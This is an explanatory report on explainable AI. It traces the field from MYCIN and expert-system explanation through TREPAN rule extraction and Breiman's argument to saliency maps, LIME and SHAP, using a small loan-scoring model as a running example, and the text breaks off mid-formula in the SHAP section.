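# What an explainable AI system should provide, and how the field grew out of black-box methods

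## Black boxes, explanations and the four disputed properties

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. Many such systems return a result, such as a refused loan or a medical diagnosis, without explaining how they reached it. People want explanations for different reasons. Developers look for faults, and auditors look for signs of discrimination. Doctors have to judge whether to rely on a prediction, and people whose applications were refused may want to contest the decision or succeed next time. Researchers have developed many methods for producing explanations, but they have not agreed on what an explanation must achieve to count as a good one.

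### A small model that scores loan applicants

Most of these systems are built around a model, a procedure that takes in facts about a case and returns a number or a label. In machine learning, a training program develops this procedure, instead of a person writing it by hand, by adjusting it over many past cases with known outcomes until its outputs fit those outcomes well. The result is called a trained model, and each fact it takes in is called an input feature. The output is often a score, such as an estimate of how likely a borrower is to default. To turn a score into a decision, someone has to choose a threshold, and the decision depends on which side of it the score falls.

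A hypothetical lender uses a model with three yes-or-no features: whether the applicant has missed a payment (M), whether they have high debt (D), and whether they have spent only a short time in their current job (S). The model returns a refusal score between 0 and 1, and the lender refuses applicants who score 0.50 or above. The features allow eight combinations, so the whole model fits in a table.

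| Facts about the applicant | Refusal score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 0.10 | Approve |
| M | 0.50 | Refuse |
| D | 0.30 | Approve |
| S | 0.30 | Approve |
| M and D | 0.55 | Refuse |
| M and S | 0.60 | Refuse |
| D and S | 0.85 | Refuse |
| M, D and S | 0.90 | Refuse |

The applicant in the example has all three facts on file, scores 0.90 and gets a refusal.

Even in a model this small, the effects do not simply add up. A missed payment raises the score by 0.40 for an applicant with nothing else on file, but by only 0.05 for one who already has high debt and a short time in the job. This lender accepts either high debt or a short time in the job on its own, but the two together bring the score to 0.85.

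Real credit models use more detailed information, and more of it. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) reports that the US credit-scoring company FICO used features such as debt ratio, the average age of accounts and the number of late payments. FICO trained its models with logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and turns the sum into a probability, and gave interpretability as a reason for choosing it.

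### Secrecy and complexity

A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose workings they cannot follow. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) explains that the function may be too complicated for any human to comprehend, or it may be proprietary. Rudin's example of a proprietary model is COMPAS, a commercial tool that the US justice system was using to predict reoffending in bail and parole decisions, and whose owner kept the formula private. Rudin's example of a complicated model is a deep neural network, which passes its input through many layers of calculation.

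The distinction matters because the remedies differ. If the invented lender keeps its eight-row table secret, publishing the table would end the secrecy. With forty yes-or-no features instead of three, the table would have more than a trillion rows, and publishing it would help almost nobody. Héder, a researcher at the Hungarian institute SZTAKI, finds the term "black box" odd for this reason, since anyone with access to a machine-learning model can examine every bit of it but still not understand it. Héder prefers "epistemic opacity", meaning opacity in the sense of missing knowledge.

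Defined that way, opacity depends on the person. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) says in its definition of a black box that the same model can be opaque to a customer, or to a doctor with no training in AI, but a "glass box" to its developers. The largest neural networks are opaque to their developers too.

### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

One response to complexity is to build an interpretable model, whose workings people can follow. The usual examples are short rule lists and small scorecards that add up a few points. The other response is to keep the black box and produce a post-hoc explanation in a separate step after training. Lipton calls the property of interpretable models transparency and says it answers the question "how does the model work?", while a post-hoc explanation answers "what else can the model tell me?" People often give post-hoc explanations when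 they state reasons for their decisions. These reasons can be informative even though nobody can trace the workings of the brain that produced them.

Lipton argued against sorting models into the two camps by type, with rules and decision trees on one side and neural networks on the other. On the strictest test of transparency, a person should be able to take the inputs and the model's parameters and step through every calculation in a reasonable time. The loan table passes this test easily, but a rule list with thousands of entries fails. Lipton concluded that a deep decision tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

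Many post-hoc methods build a surrogate, a simpler model trained to imitate the black box, and researchers commonly call the surrogate itself "the explanation". Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, considers this confusing, because in the philosophy of science an explanation is a statement about the causes of something, and a surrogate is better described as a tool for deriving such statements. Rudin would call these approximations "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations, and would prefer that high-stakes decisions use interpretable models from the start.

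Explanations can also be local, covering one decision, or global, covering the whole model. A lender's local explanation might be "This applicant has high debt and a short time in the job, and that is enough for a refusal." A global explanation of the same model might be "The lender refuses everyone with a missed payment, and everyone with both high debt and a short time in the job." Héder traces the word "local" to geometry. If cases are points in a mathematical space, an explanation of one point should also apply to nearby points. "Global" was probably just chosen as the apparent opposite. Local methods are appealing because the boundary between approvals and refusals can be close to a straight line near one applicant, however tangled it is across all possible applicants.

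Explanations come in many formats. ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability* (2025), a specification from the two main international standards bodies, has separate headings for numeric, visual, textual, structured and example-based explanations, and for interactive tools. Sorted by content, four forms account for most of what a reader will meet:

- A rule gives conditions under which the output follows: "if there is a missed payment, refuse."
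- A feature attribution gives each input a number for its share in the output. One crude way to get the numbers is to take away one fact at a time and note how far the applicant's 0.90 falls: 0.05 for M, 0.30 for D, 0.35 for S. Other ways of calculating give other numbers.
- A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different: "with no missed payment and lower debt, the score would have been 0.30 and the lender would have approved."
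- An explanation by example points to other cases: "these earlier applicants had the same three facts on file, and the lender refused them too."

### "Interpretable" and "explainable"

The meanings of "interpretable" and "explainable" often differ from one paper to the next. *Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning* (Zschech, Weinzierl and Kraus, 2026) collects definitions from thirteen well-known works. One of them, by the computer scientist Tim Miller, equates the two words. In another, interpretability depends on the person doing the interpreting, while explainability is a property of the algorithm. Rudin defines an interpretable model as one whose form obeys constraints that make it useful or sensible to people in its domain, and explainable machine learning as the practice of adding a second model to account for a black box. Molnar treated the words as interchangeable in an earlier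 version of *Interpretability*, a chapter of his widely used textbook, but the 2025 edition, as Zschech and colleagues quote it, makes explainability the stronger term, which requires interpretability and additional context.

Two sources come close to swapping the definitions of explainability and interpretability. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) is a chapter of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's framework for managing AI risks, which is now under revision. It uses explainability for "how" the system made a decision, and interpretability for "why" it did and what the decision means to the user. The white paper *Transparent AI* (2025) uses interpretability for how the model functions internally and explainability for why it made a particular decision.

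NIST's version draws on psychology. Broniatowski (2021), in *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, illustrates it with a car's "check engine" light. The explanation is that the car's program detected irregular fuel flow, while the interpretation, for the driver, is that the car needs a mechanic. Practitioners seem to lean towards the white paper's usage. In interviews for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), ten of fifteen participants tied explainability to a model's outputs, regardless of its internal workings, and ten tied interpretability to those workings.

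The matter is still unsettled. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, found three positions in the literature as of October 2026. Some authors hold that a model with transparent workings explains its results by default. Others hold that every explainable model is interpretable, but not every interpretable model yields a valid explanation. A third group makes no distinction between interpretable and explainable models.

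Some of this disagreement is only about labels, but it matters in practice. A contract that requires an "explainable" credit model requires an account of the mechanism under NIST's definition, but the reasons for individual refusals under the white paper's. This report uses the terms much as Rudin does. An "interpretable" model is one whose own workings people can follow. An "explanation" is any account of a model or one of its outputs given to a person, and it is "post-hoc" if a separate step produced it after training. "Explainable AI" means the whole field, including interpretable models.

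### Four properties and an open debate

Four properties come up again and again when people argue about what makes an explanation good.

Fidelity is how closely the explanation matches what the model does; many papers call it faithfulness. Simplicity is how little the explanation contains, measured, for example, by the number of conditions, features or new concepts. Comprehensibility is how well a given person understands the explanation, as shown by what they can then predict or which questions they can answer. Actionability is how far the explanation lets a given person take useful action they would not otherwise have taken.

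A researcher can measure simplicity, and at least some kinds of fidelity, using only the model and the explanation, but comprehensibility and actionability depend on who receives the explanation. In *How should an explanation be?*, Bringas Colmenarejo, State and Comandé (2025) give the example of a loan applicant who wants to know why the lender refused and what might change the result. The applicant needs something fundamentally different from what a data scientist needs to debug the same model.

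That article, which combines law and computer science, calls the question of what explanations should be like "still an open debate". It reviews the technical literature and identifies five recurring properties, which only partly match the four above.

Fidelity is on both lists. The article's "complexity" covers two of the four properties. The authors also call it "comprehensibility" and define it as how understandable the explanation is to its user, but the typical measure they give is the number of conditions in a rule, which measures length. Shorter explanations may well be easier to understand, but even a one-line explanation is useless to an applicant who doesn't know its terms. Molnar's textbook, in the chapter *Properties of Explanations*, similarly mixes the two, listing both size and people's ability to predict the model as measures. It also calls comprehensibility "the elephant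 in the room", extremely important and difficult to define.

The other three properties on the 2025 list have no counterpart among the four. Accuracy is how well the explanation predicts the true outcome for new cases. It differs from fidelity because an explanation can match a model perfectly while the model is wrong about who will repay. Robustness means that similar cases receive similar explanations. Homogeneity means that fidelity is the same for different groups, such as women and men. Actionability is missing from the five, even though the loan applicant in the authors' example wants to explore ways of changing the decision. The authors present the list as a basic set that people should add to or cut from as each case requires, and they want user studies alongside the measurements.

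What divides the four properties is easier to see with a refusal letter to write. Suppose the lender has room for one explanation to the applicant with all three facts on file. Each of these candidates favours one property:

- For fidelity, the letter reproduces all eight rows of the table, gives the threshold of 0.50, and marks the last row, with its score of 0.90, as the applicant's.
- For simplicity: "We refused your application because you missed a payment."
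- For comprehensibility: "We refuse anyone who has missed a payment. We also refuse anyone who has high debt and has only just started a job, though either of those alone would be fine. You have missed a payment, and you have the other two as well."
- For actionability: "Bring your debt down, and apply again once the missed payment is no longer on your record. With those two changes your score would be 0.30, and we would approve the loan."

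## Explanation before deep learning: expert systems and rule extraction

Programmers faced these choices long before machine learning became the usual way to build AI systems. In the 1970s and 1980s, much AI research went into expert systems, programs that apply rules supplied by human specialists. The best known, MYCIN, was developed at Stanford University and advised physicians on which organism was causing an infection and which drugs to give. Its developers could accurately print the rules behind any piece of advice, but they took several years to find out how much those rules left unexplained.

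### MYCIN's WHY and HOW

A MYCIN rule links conditions to a conclusion. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, gives the example that if an organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test) and round, there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that it is Neisseria. The 0.8 is a certainty factor, which measures how strongly to believe the conclusion if the conditions definitely hold. MYCIN worked backwards from a goal, such as identifying an organism, by finding the rules that could settle it and checking their conditions. Any unknown condition became a new goal, which the program pursued through further rules or by asking the physician.

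According to the project's own history, *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, MYCIN's explanations began as a debugging tool for programmers. Edward Shortliffe added a RULE command that displayed the rule behind MYCIN's current question, written in the programming language LISP. The team realised that an English version would partly justify the question to a physician. They could produce one automatically because every rule used components from a library of only 60, each with its own English template. Randall Davis then turned RULE into WHY, which a user could repeat to trace the reasoning up to the topmost goal, and added HOW, which traced it back down. Both commands relied on a "history tree", which recorded every goal, the rules MYCIN had tried for it and whether each rule had succeeded.

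Scott and colleagues reproduce an exchange in which a physician types WHY in response to MYCIN's question about whether a patient caught an infection in hospital. The program displays its interpretation of the WHY, then explains that the information will help determine the organism's category. It has already established that the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative (able to grow with or without oxygen). If the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, Rule 037 gives strongly suggestive evidence that the organism belongs to the enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes E. coli. A second WHY produces the explanation that the category is needed to determine the organism's identity, using Rule 003. The physician then asks HOW the program established that the organism was facultative, and it shows that Rule 027 gave evidence of 0.8 for this. When the physician asks HOW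 it established that the organism is gram-negative, the program displays "You said so" and the number of the question.

These answers had high fidelity because the program produced them from the rules it was running and its record of running them.

In 1973, when MYCIN still had only the RULE command, Gorry published an essay that the MYCIN team later called a landmark. Gorry's group at MIT had built a program for diagnosing acute kidney failure. It made good decisions, but Gorry thought its mathematical method was too narrow to be the sole basis of a program for clinicians. Gorry argued that for experts to use and improve a program directly, it had to explain the reasons for its actions "in terms that the physician can understand" and identify the steps and facts it had used, so that the expert could correct them. Explanations therefore had to be both comprehensible and faithful to the program's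 reasoning. The MYCIN team accepted that RULE fell short, and made explanation a major part of their work for the next two years.

They eventually listed five overlapping reasons for wanting explanations: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. Builders and users need to understand a system's knowledge to maintain it and use it well. Debugging matters because builders add rules a few at a time. Users who learn something from a system are likely to return to it, and potential users and their managers are more likely to accept one whose reasoning looks sensible on test cases. Persuasion matters because physicians are morally and legally responsible for their decisions, so they must understand why the advice is appropriate and sometimes need convincing. It fits a little less well with the other four reasons, because an explanation can persuade people without being accurate.

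The history also cites a survey of 200 physicians who ranked good explanations as the most important requirement for a consultation system. *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, Teach and Shortliffe's report on the survey, gives the number as 146. The physicians rated fifteen possible capabilities from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). Explaining decisions came first, with an average of 1.42, and being portable and flexible came second, with 1.14. Never making an incorrect diagnosis scored −0.45. The sample was not typical, since 85 of the physicians had signed up for a course on medical computing and only 61 of the 149 others approached returned the questionnaire. The larger limitation is that the survey recorded what physicians expected to want, and nearly half of them had no experience with computers. It did not test whether explanations improved anyone's decisions.

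### What an accurate trace left out

William Clancey found the gap when he tried to teach with MYCIN. GUIDON, a tutoring program for medical students, reused MYCIN's rules and explanations, and in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* Clancey reports his surprise at how little they could help a student. One rule prevented MYCIN from prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to a child under eight. The rule exists because the drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but MYCIN could apply it without this information, which nobody had included. The invented lender has the same limitation if it can state that high debt and a short time in the job together mean refusal, but not why the combination is so much worse than either alone.

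Clancey called the missing justification "support" knowledge. MYCIN also lacked knowledge of strategy (a plan for what to investigate first) and of structure (the categories needed to apply that plan to a case, such as common and unusual causes of a disease). So it could not explain the order of its questions. Often there was no medical reason for the order, because MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them. For example, it asked about alcoholism before steroids, possibly only because rule 535 comes before rule 543.

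Adding the missing knowledge is difficult, partly because physicians often could not justify rules they believed and followed. Explanations also have no natural stopping point, and the full explanation of the tetracycline rule soon reaches the theory of chemical bonding. Clancey concluded that a satisfying explanation has to connect with something the listener already knows, so the right depth depends on the listener and the purpose. A demonstration program restated MYCIN's 40 rules for diagnosing bacterial meningitis as steps in one familiar story, in which an organism enters the body, travels to the site of infection, multiplies and causes symptoms. For the rule about alcoholism, the program explained that alcoholics can breathe organisms from the mouth and throat into the lungs, and that their resistance to infection is low.

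Clancey also noticed that a false explanation can be useful. Medical students long learned that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis because bacteria "eat" glucose. Biologists have discredited that explanation, but it still helps students remember the link.

William Swartout, then at MIT, found the same problem in a program made of ordinary procedures instead of separate rules. The Digitalis Therapy Advisor recommended doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in excess, and explained itself by translating its code into English. *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981) shows how poorly this could work. The program's account of how it had checked a patient's thyroid function consisted largely of record-keeping, such as adding the condition to a list called "reasons of reduction", and barely indicated that it was about to lower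 the dose. When a user asked why it needed the patient's calcium level, the program replied that its top goal was to begin therapy, that one step was to check sensitivities, and that it was now checking sensitivity due to calcium. The reply was accurate but didn't tell a physician what calcium had to do with digitalis.

The programmers knew the reason for each step when they wrote the code, but the program could run without that knowledge. Swartout compared this to baking a cake from a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. One remedy was to write explanations in advance and store them next to the code, but then somebody could change the code and forget to update the text.

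Swartout's alternative, XPLAIN, had the computer write the program itself and keep a record of its reasons. It worked like this:

1. Swartout gave it a model of the medical facts. High calcium and low potassium, for example, can each lead to a dangerous heart rhythm, and so can too much digitalis.
2. Swartout also gave it general principles of treatment. One was that if some finding makes a drug's harmful effects worse, a patient with that finding should get less of the drug.
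3. An automatic programmer started from the goal "administer digitalis" and broke it into smaller goals by matching the principles to the facts, until it reached operations simple enough for a computer to carry out.
4. XPLAIN kept the resulting tree of goals. When a physician asked why, it found the principle behind the current step and translated it into English, along with the facts that had matched.

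When asked why it needed the potassium level, Swartout's new program, XPLAIN, explained that low potassium and digitalis can both cause a dangerous heart rhythm, so it reduces the dose if potassium is low. When then asked about calcium, it gave a shorter answer and pointed out the similarity. The answers are clearly better than the old program's, but the evidence for the improvement is limited to a side-by-side comparison of samples. Swartout chose the problem after informal trials in which medical students and fellows used the old program and asked questions aloud. Some of them were confused about what its terms meant, and XPLAIN did not address that.

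### Requirements for an explanation

Swartout, Johanna Moore, Cécile Paris and others developed the idea into a general framework called Explainable Expert Systems. Drawing on that work and on studies of how people explain things to each other, Moore and Paris (1991), in *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*, set out nine requirements:

- Fidelity: the explanation accurately reflects the system's knowledge and reasoning. The system must therefore generate it from the same knowledge it uses to solve problems, and not from text written beforehand.
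- Knowledge from multiple sources: the system has definitions, facts, problem-solving methods and a record of what it did, and can pick out what a question calls for.
- Naturalness: explanations follow the patterns of human conversation and form a coherent whole.
- Responsiveness: the system answers follow-up questions, and offers another explanation if the user is not satisfied.
- Flexibility: it has several ways of answering the same question and can present information from different perspectives.
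- Sensitivity: it takes into account the user's knowledge and goals, the situation and the conversation so far.
- Extensibility: developers can easily add new types of question and new ways of answering.
- Portability: the general strategies do not depend on one subject, and developers can add special ones for theirs.
- Adaptive capabilities: the system improves its strategies through experience with users.

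Moore and Paris put fidelity first because they think users cannot trust an explanation without it. Naturalness, responsiveness, flexibility and sensitivity all affect comprehensibility, which they treat as something that develops over a conversation. In their example, a program advises a programmer to replace one LISP command with another because the new one works on any "generalized variable". The program adds a definition of the term because its record of this user shows that the term is unfamiliar. Moore and Paris do not list simplicity or actionability as separate requirements.

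Swartout and Moore published a shorter list in 1993. They kept fidelity, grouped much of the rest under understandability, and added sufficiency, which means the system has enough knowledge to answer users' questions. They also said that explanation should not make a system much harder to build or slower to run.

*A New Approach to Expert System Explanations* (Barzilay, McCullough and colleagues, 1998) observed that developers had been slow to adopt the framework because it required them to write down abstract knowledge that the system did not seem to need for its main job. A rival approach left the expert system unchanged and used a separate process to construct a causal chain from the input data to the conclusion. This was an early form of post-hoc explanation. It could be easier to follow than the system's own reasoning, but nothing guaranteed that the system had reached its conclusion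 the same way. The paper objected mainly that the explainer had to repeat much of the expert system's reasoning.

### Rules from neural networks

All these methods assumed that people had written down the system's knowledge. In 1988 the British AI researcher Donald Michie proposed judging learning programs partly by whether people could understand what the programs had learned. But neural networks were by then coming back into wide use, and they had no rules to print because a network stores what it has learned as numerical weights on the connections between simple units. A full trace of the arithmetic would have described the network's computation with perfect fidelity, but it would have been useless to almost everyone.

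Researchers in the 1990s tried to extract rules from trained networks. Some looked for combinations of inputs that would switch on each unit inside the network. Others studied only how the network's outputs depended on its inputs. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle surveyed both approaches in 1995 and proposed judging extracted rules by their accuracy on new cases, their fidelity to the network, their consistency from one training run to the next, and their comprehensibility. They measured comprehensibility by counting rules and conditions, so the use of length as a stand-in for understanding dates back to at least 1995.

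The best-known algorithm from this period is TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik presented in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1996). It imitates a network with a decision tree, a series of questions that ends in an answer. Ordinary tree-learning programs run short of data as they go, because each new branch contains fewer examples. TREPAN avoids this by inventing cases and asking the network to classify them:

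1. Start with a single node that covers every case and gives the network's most common answer.
2. Collect the training cases that reach the node. If there are too few, invent more that satisfy the conditions on the path to it, with feature values that resemble the real data, and query the network for its answers.
3. Choose the question that best separates the network's answers. It can take the form "do at least *m* of these *n* conditions hold?"
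4. Decide which node to expand next. TREPAN multiplies the share of cases that reach a node by the share of those on which the tree and the network disagree, and picks the node with the highest result.
5. Stop when the remaining nodes almost certainly contain only one answer each, or when the tree reaches a size limit. Then measure fidelity as the share of test cases on which the tree and the network agree.

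Suppose the lender's model were a neural network and the eight combinations of facts were equally common. A tree with no questions would always predict "refuse", which matches the network on five of the eight combinations. Adding a question about missed payments raises that to seven. The tree and the network both predict "refuse" for everyone with a missed payment, so that branch needs no more questions. The other branch receives half the cases and is wrong on a quarter of them, so its priority is 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. TREPAN splits this branch on whether the applicant has both high debt and a short time in the job, and the tree then matches the network on all eight combinations.

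TREPAN's tree was built only from the network's decisions, so it does not reproduce the network's scores and treats an applicant at 0.50 the same as one at 0.90. Agreement on outputs is also weaker than what Moore and Paris meant by fidelity, since a tree can give the same answers as a network without working anything like it. In Craven and Shavlik's tests, the extracted trees agreed with their networks on most cases and predicted outcomes better than trees trained directly on the data. TREPAN's tree is a surrogate for the whole model, and in 2016 LIME applied the same idea to one prediction at a time.

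### Breiman's case for opaque prediction

People who extracted rules treated opacity as a defect to repair, but the statistician Leo Breiman thought it was often worth accepting. *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001) begins by describing nature as a black box that turns inputs into outcomes. Breiman estimated that 98% of statisticians assumed a form for the process inside the box, such as logistic regression, fitted it to the data and drew conclusions from the fitted parameters. The rest treated the process as unknown and looked for any function that predicted new outcomes well.

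Breiman sided with the minority, arguing that conclusions from a fitted model describe the model, and describe nature only as far as the model imitates it. The best test of that imitation is how well the model predicts cases it has not seen, and complicated methods often predict better. Breiman gave single decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. Random forests, Breiman's own method of combining the votes of many trees, got an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. Very different models can also predict equally well, so a readable model may offer only one of several plausible explanations.

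Breiman thought analysts could choose accuracy and still learn about the data. In one example, which used records of 155 hepatitis patients, logistic regression had an error rate of 17.4% in predicting who would survive, and a random forest had 12.3%. Breiman then scrambled each variable in turn to see how much worse the forest's predictions became. The variables that mattered most were different from those the regression had picked out. The forest's lower error rate is a reason to take its list more seriously, but it doesn't prove the list right, and the data set was small. In a reply in the same journal issue, Bradley Efron wrote that the paper looked like an argument for "black boxes with lots of knobs to twiddle". Breiman was thinking of analysts who want to learn from data, not of refused applicants.

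### "Explainable AI" in an army training game

The word "explainable" was in use well before the term "XAI". *Explainable Expert Systems* (Paris) is the final report on a project of that name funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The phrase "Explainable AI" and its abbreviation are usually traced to *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso, 2004). The system was part of Full Spectrum Command, a computer game that the US Army used to train infantry captains. The player gave orders to platoons, and the game's AI broke each order into tasks for smaller units and individual soldiers. As that AI grew more complex, players could lose track of how their orders led to the soldiers' actions, or blame the software for their own mistakes.

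Programmers had written this AI's tasks by hand, and none of it had learned from data. Van Lent and colleagues named MYCIN and Explainable Expert Systems among the systems they had modelled theirs on. The system logged events during a mission, and in the review afterwards the player could click on a soldier and choose from five questions about the soldier's platoon, covering its mission, progress, organisation, number of soldiers and remaining ammunition. The system answered by filling in sentence templates with details from the log. A typical answer was that the platoon's mission was to clear a building in two steps, securing the perimeter and then assaulting.

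Early versions also explained the behaviour of smaller units. The developers removed those explanations because they drew players' attention away from the platoons and exposed behaviour that did not follow army doctrine. In an Army evaluation, 60% of the soldiers thought the game had high training value, but the published results did not mention the explanations.

Van Lent and colleagues acknowledged that the system could not answer some questions a player might reasonably ask, such as "Why do I need to secure the perimeter before I assault the ..." The program had the order of the steps but not the reason for it, the same limitation Clancey had found in MYCIN two decades earlier. Their preferred remedy, close to Swartout's, was to give the system the basic principles of the domain, have it plan its behaviour from them, and answer the question by retracing the plan.

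## How deep learning led to methods for explaining black boxes

The programmers of Full Spectrum Command could have supplied the missing reason for securing a perimeter first, because people had written the soldiers' tasks. Deep neural networks, which dominated AI research after 2012, learn their behavior from data instead of having people write it. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, where programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories, a deep neural network won with an error rate of 16.4%, compared with 26.1% for the runner-up. The network had about 60 million learned numbers, none with a meaning that a person could look up.

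Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, reported those error rates but wrote that there was still little insight into how such networks achieved them. They called this "deeply unsatisfactory" from a scientific standpoint. Without that insight, researchers had to improve networks by trial and error. The people building deep networks were among the first to want explanations of them, and much of what they produced was visual.

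### Pictures of what a network responds to

A convolutional network, the kind that won the contest, passes an image through a series of layers. Each layer slides small learned patterns, called filters, across the output of the layer below and records how strongly each position matches. The record for one filter is called a feature map. To find out what had caused a strong response in a feature map, Zeiler and Fergus kept that response, set every other response in the layer to zero, and ran the layers' operations backwards to the pixels.

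The resulting pictures showed corners and coloured edges in the second layer, textures such as mesh in the third, dogs' faces and birds' legs in the fourth, and whole objects such as keyboards in the fifth. They also showed that one fifth-layer map was responding to the grass in the background of image patches that otherwise seemed to have little in common. The pictures also exposed a fault in the contest winner, whose first layer had very coarse and very fine patterns but few in between. Zeiler and Fergus made the filters smaller, spaced them more closely, and got a more accurate network.

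They also slid a grey square across photographs and watched the network's output. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, the probability of "Pomeranian" fell sharply, and if a ball was still visible, the network predicted "tennis ball" instead.

Covering an image piece by piece takes many runs of the network. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, needed only one backward pass. They reasoned that if a category's score were a weighted sum of the pixels, the weights would show which pixels mattered. A deep network is nothing like a weighted sum overall, but close to one particular image $I_0$ a weighted sum approximates it:

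$$S_c(I) \approx w^{T} I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

Here $S_c$ is the score for category $c$, and $w$ is its gradient, the rate at which the score changes with each pixel. Plotting the size of each pixel's gradient produces a saliency map. The brightest pixels are those where a small change would move the score most, and Simonyan and colleagues expected them to lie on the object. They tested this by entering a 2013 contest for locating objects, using a network that had learned only from category labels. Its error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for a winner trained on the objects' positions, so the maps carried a good deal of information about where objects were.

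A gradient measures sensitivity, which can differ from contribution. For example, removing the refused loan applicant's missed payment lowers the score by only 0.05, so by this standard it hardly matters, yet a missed payment is enough for a refusal on its own.

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, divided up the score itself instead. Their method starts with the score for a category and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. *What is relevant in a text document?*, which applies the method to written documents, gives the rule that the relevance values in each layer must add up to the original score. Each pixel or word gets a positive number if it counted for the category and a negative one if it counted against.

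*Grad-CAM* (2016) takes the feature maps in the last convolutional layer, uses gradients to weight each one by how strongly a category's score depends on it, and adds them up to produce a coarse heat map over the image. The heat map can also show what a network used in the image when it wrote a caption or answered a question. In the paper's user studies, the heat maps helped untrained people tell a stronger network from a weaker one.

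These pictures are easy to look at, which made them persuasive before anyone had checked them thoroughly. Researchers later found that some kinds of map barely change when the network's learned numbers are scrambled.

### LIME

Computing gradients and relevance scores requires access to the inside of the network. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), a method designed to work on any model. Like TREPAN, LIME builds a surrogate from invented cases, but only for the neighbourhood of one case.

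Ribeiro and colleagues write the aim as a formula:

$$\xi(x) = \underset{g \in G}{\arg\min}\; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

The black box is $f$, the case is $x$, and $G$ is a family of possible explanations, such as short weighted sums. $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly an explanation $g$ matches the black box near $x$, where $\pi_x$ defines "near". $\Omega$ measures how complicated $g$ is. LIME picks the explanation with the lowest total, so it trades fidelity directly against simplicity. It works as follows:

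1. Describe the case as a set of parts that a person can recognise, each either present or absent. For text the parts are words, for a photograph they are patches of similar pixels, and for the loan applicant they are the three facts on file. The model itself may use quite different inputs.
2. Make thousands of altered copies by removing parts at random, and record the model's output for each.
3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance $D$ from the original, $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$. The width $\sigma$ sets the size of the neighbourhood.
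4. Choose at most $K$ parts, and find the weighted sum of them that minimises $\sum \pi_x(z)\,(f(z) - g(z'))^2$, the weighted squared error over all the copies. (Here $z'$ is the list of parts present in the copy $z$.) The limit $K$ takes the place of $\Omega$, since any longer explanation counts as infinitely complex.

Suppose LIME samples all eight rows of the loan table equally often and fits a weighted sum of the three facts plus a constant. If the neighbourhood is very wide, every row counts the same, and the fitted weights are 0.25 for the missed payment, 0.275 for high debt and 0.30 for the short time in the job. If it is very narrow, only the applicant's own row and the three rows that differ from it by one fact count, and the weights are 0.05, 0.30 and 0.35, the same numbers as we get by removing one fact at a time. The formula doesn't specify which width to use. If the explanation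 is limited to two facts, it omits the missed payment at either width, although that is the only fact that leads to refusal by itself.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME's fidelity on models simple enough that they knew which features mattered, and LIME recovered more than 90% of those features. They acknowledged that no weighted sum will match a model that curves sharply even close to the case being explained, and that the chosen parts of the input can't explain some behaviour. For example, if a model labels sepia photographs "retro", no patch of the image is responsible.

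Their best-known examples are about catching bad models. One classifier sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out messages, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host" from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, 99% of them in the atheism group. On web pages about the two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was only 57.3%. A version trained without many of these misleading words did worse on the held-out messages (88.6%) but better on the web pages (69.0%). Non-experts who saw explanations from both versions were good at picking the one that would do better in the real world, whereas test accuracy would have led them to the wrong one. In another experiment, online workers with no machine-learning background deleted words that looked irrelevant. Three rounds of this took under 11 minutes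 in total and made the original classifier generalise much better.

For the other example, the researchers deliberately trained a classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, including a husky in snow that it had called a wolf. At first, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After they saw LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. This is decent evidence that explanations can reveal a crude fault. But the study had no comparison group that looked at the same pictures a second time without explanations, and the fault was easy to recognise at a glance.

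### SHAP

By 2017 there were many methods for scoring how much each input contributed to a model's output, but little guidance on choosing between them. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) showed that six of these methods, including LIME and layer-wise relevance propagation, produce explanations of the same form, a starting value plus one number for each feature that is present. To find the best way to set these numbers, they used Lloyd Shapley's 1953 method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players who contribute different amounts. In their approach, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), the features are the players and the model's output is the payoff.

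Write $v(T)$ for the model's output when only the facts in the set $T$ are present, $N$ for the set of all facts, and $n$ for their number. The Shapley value of fact $i$ is

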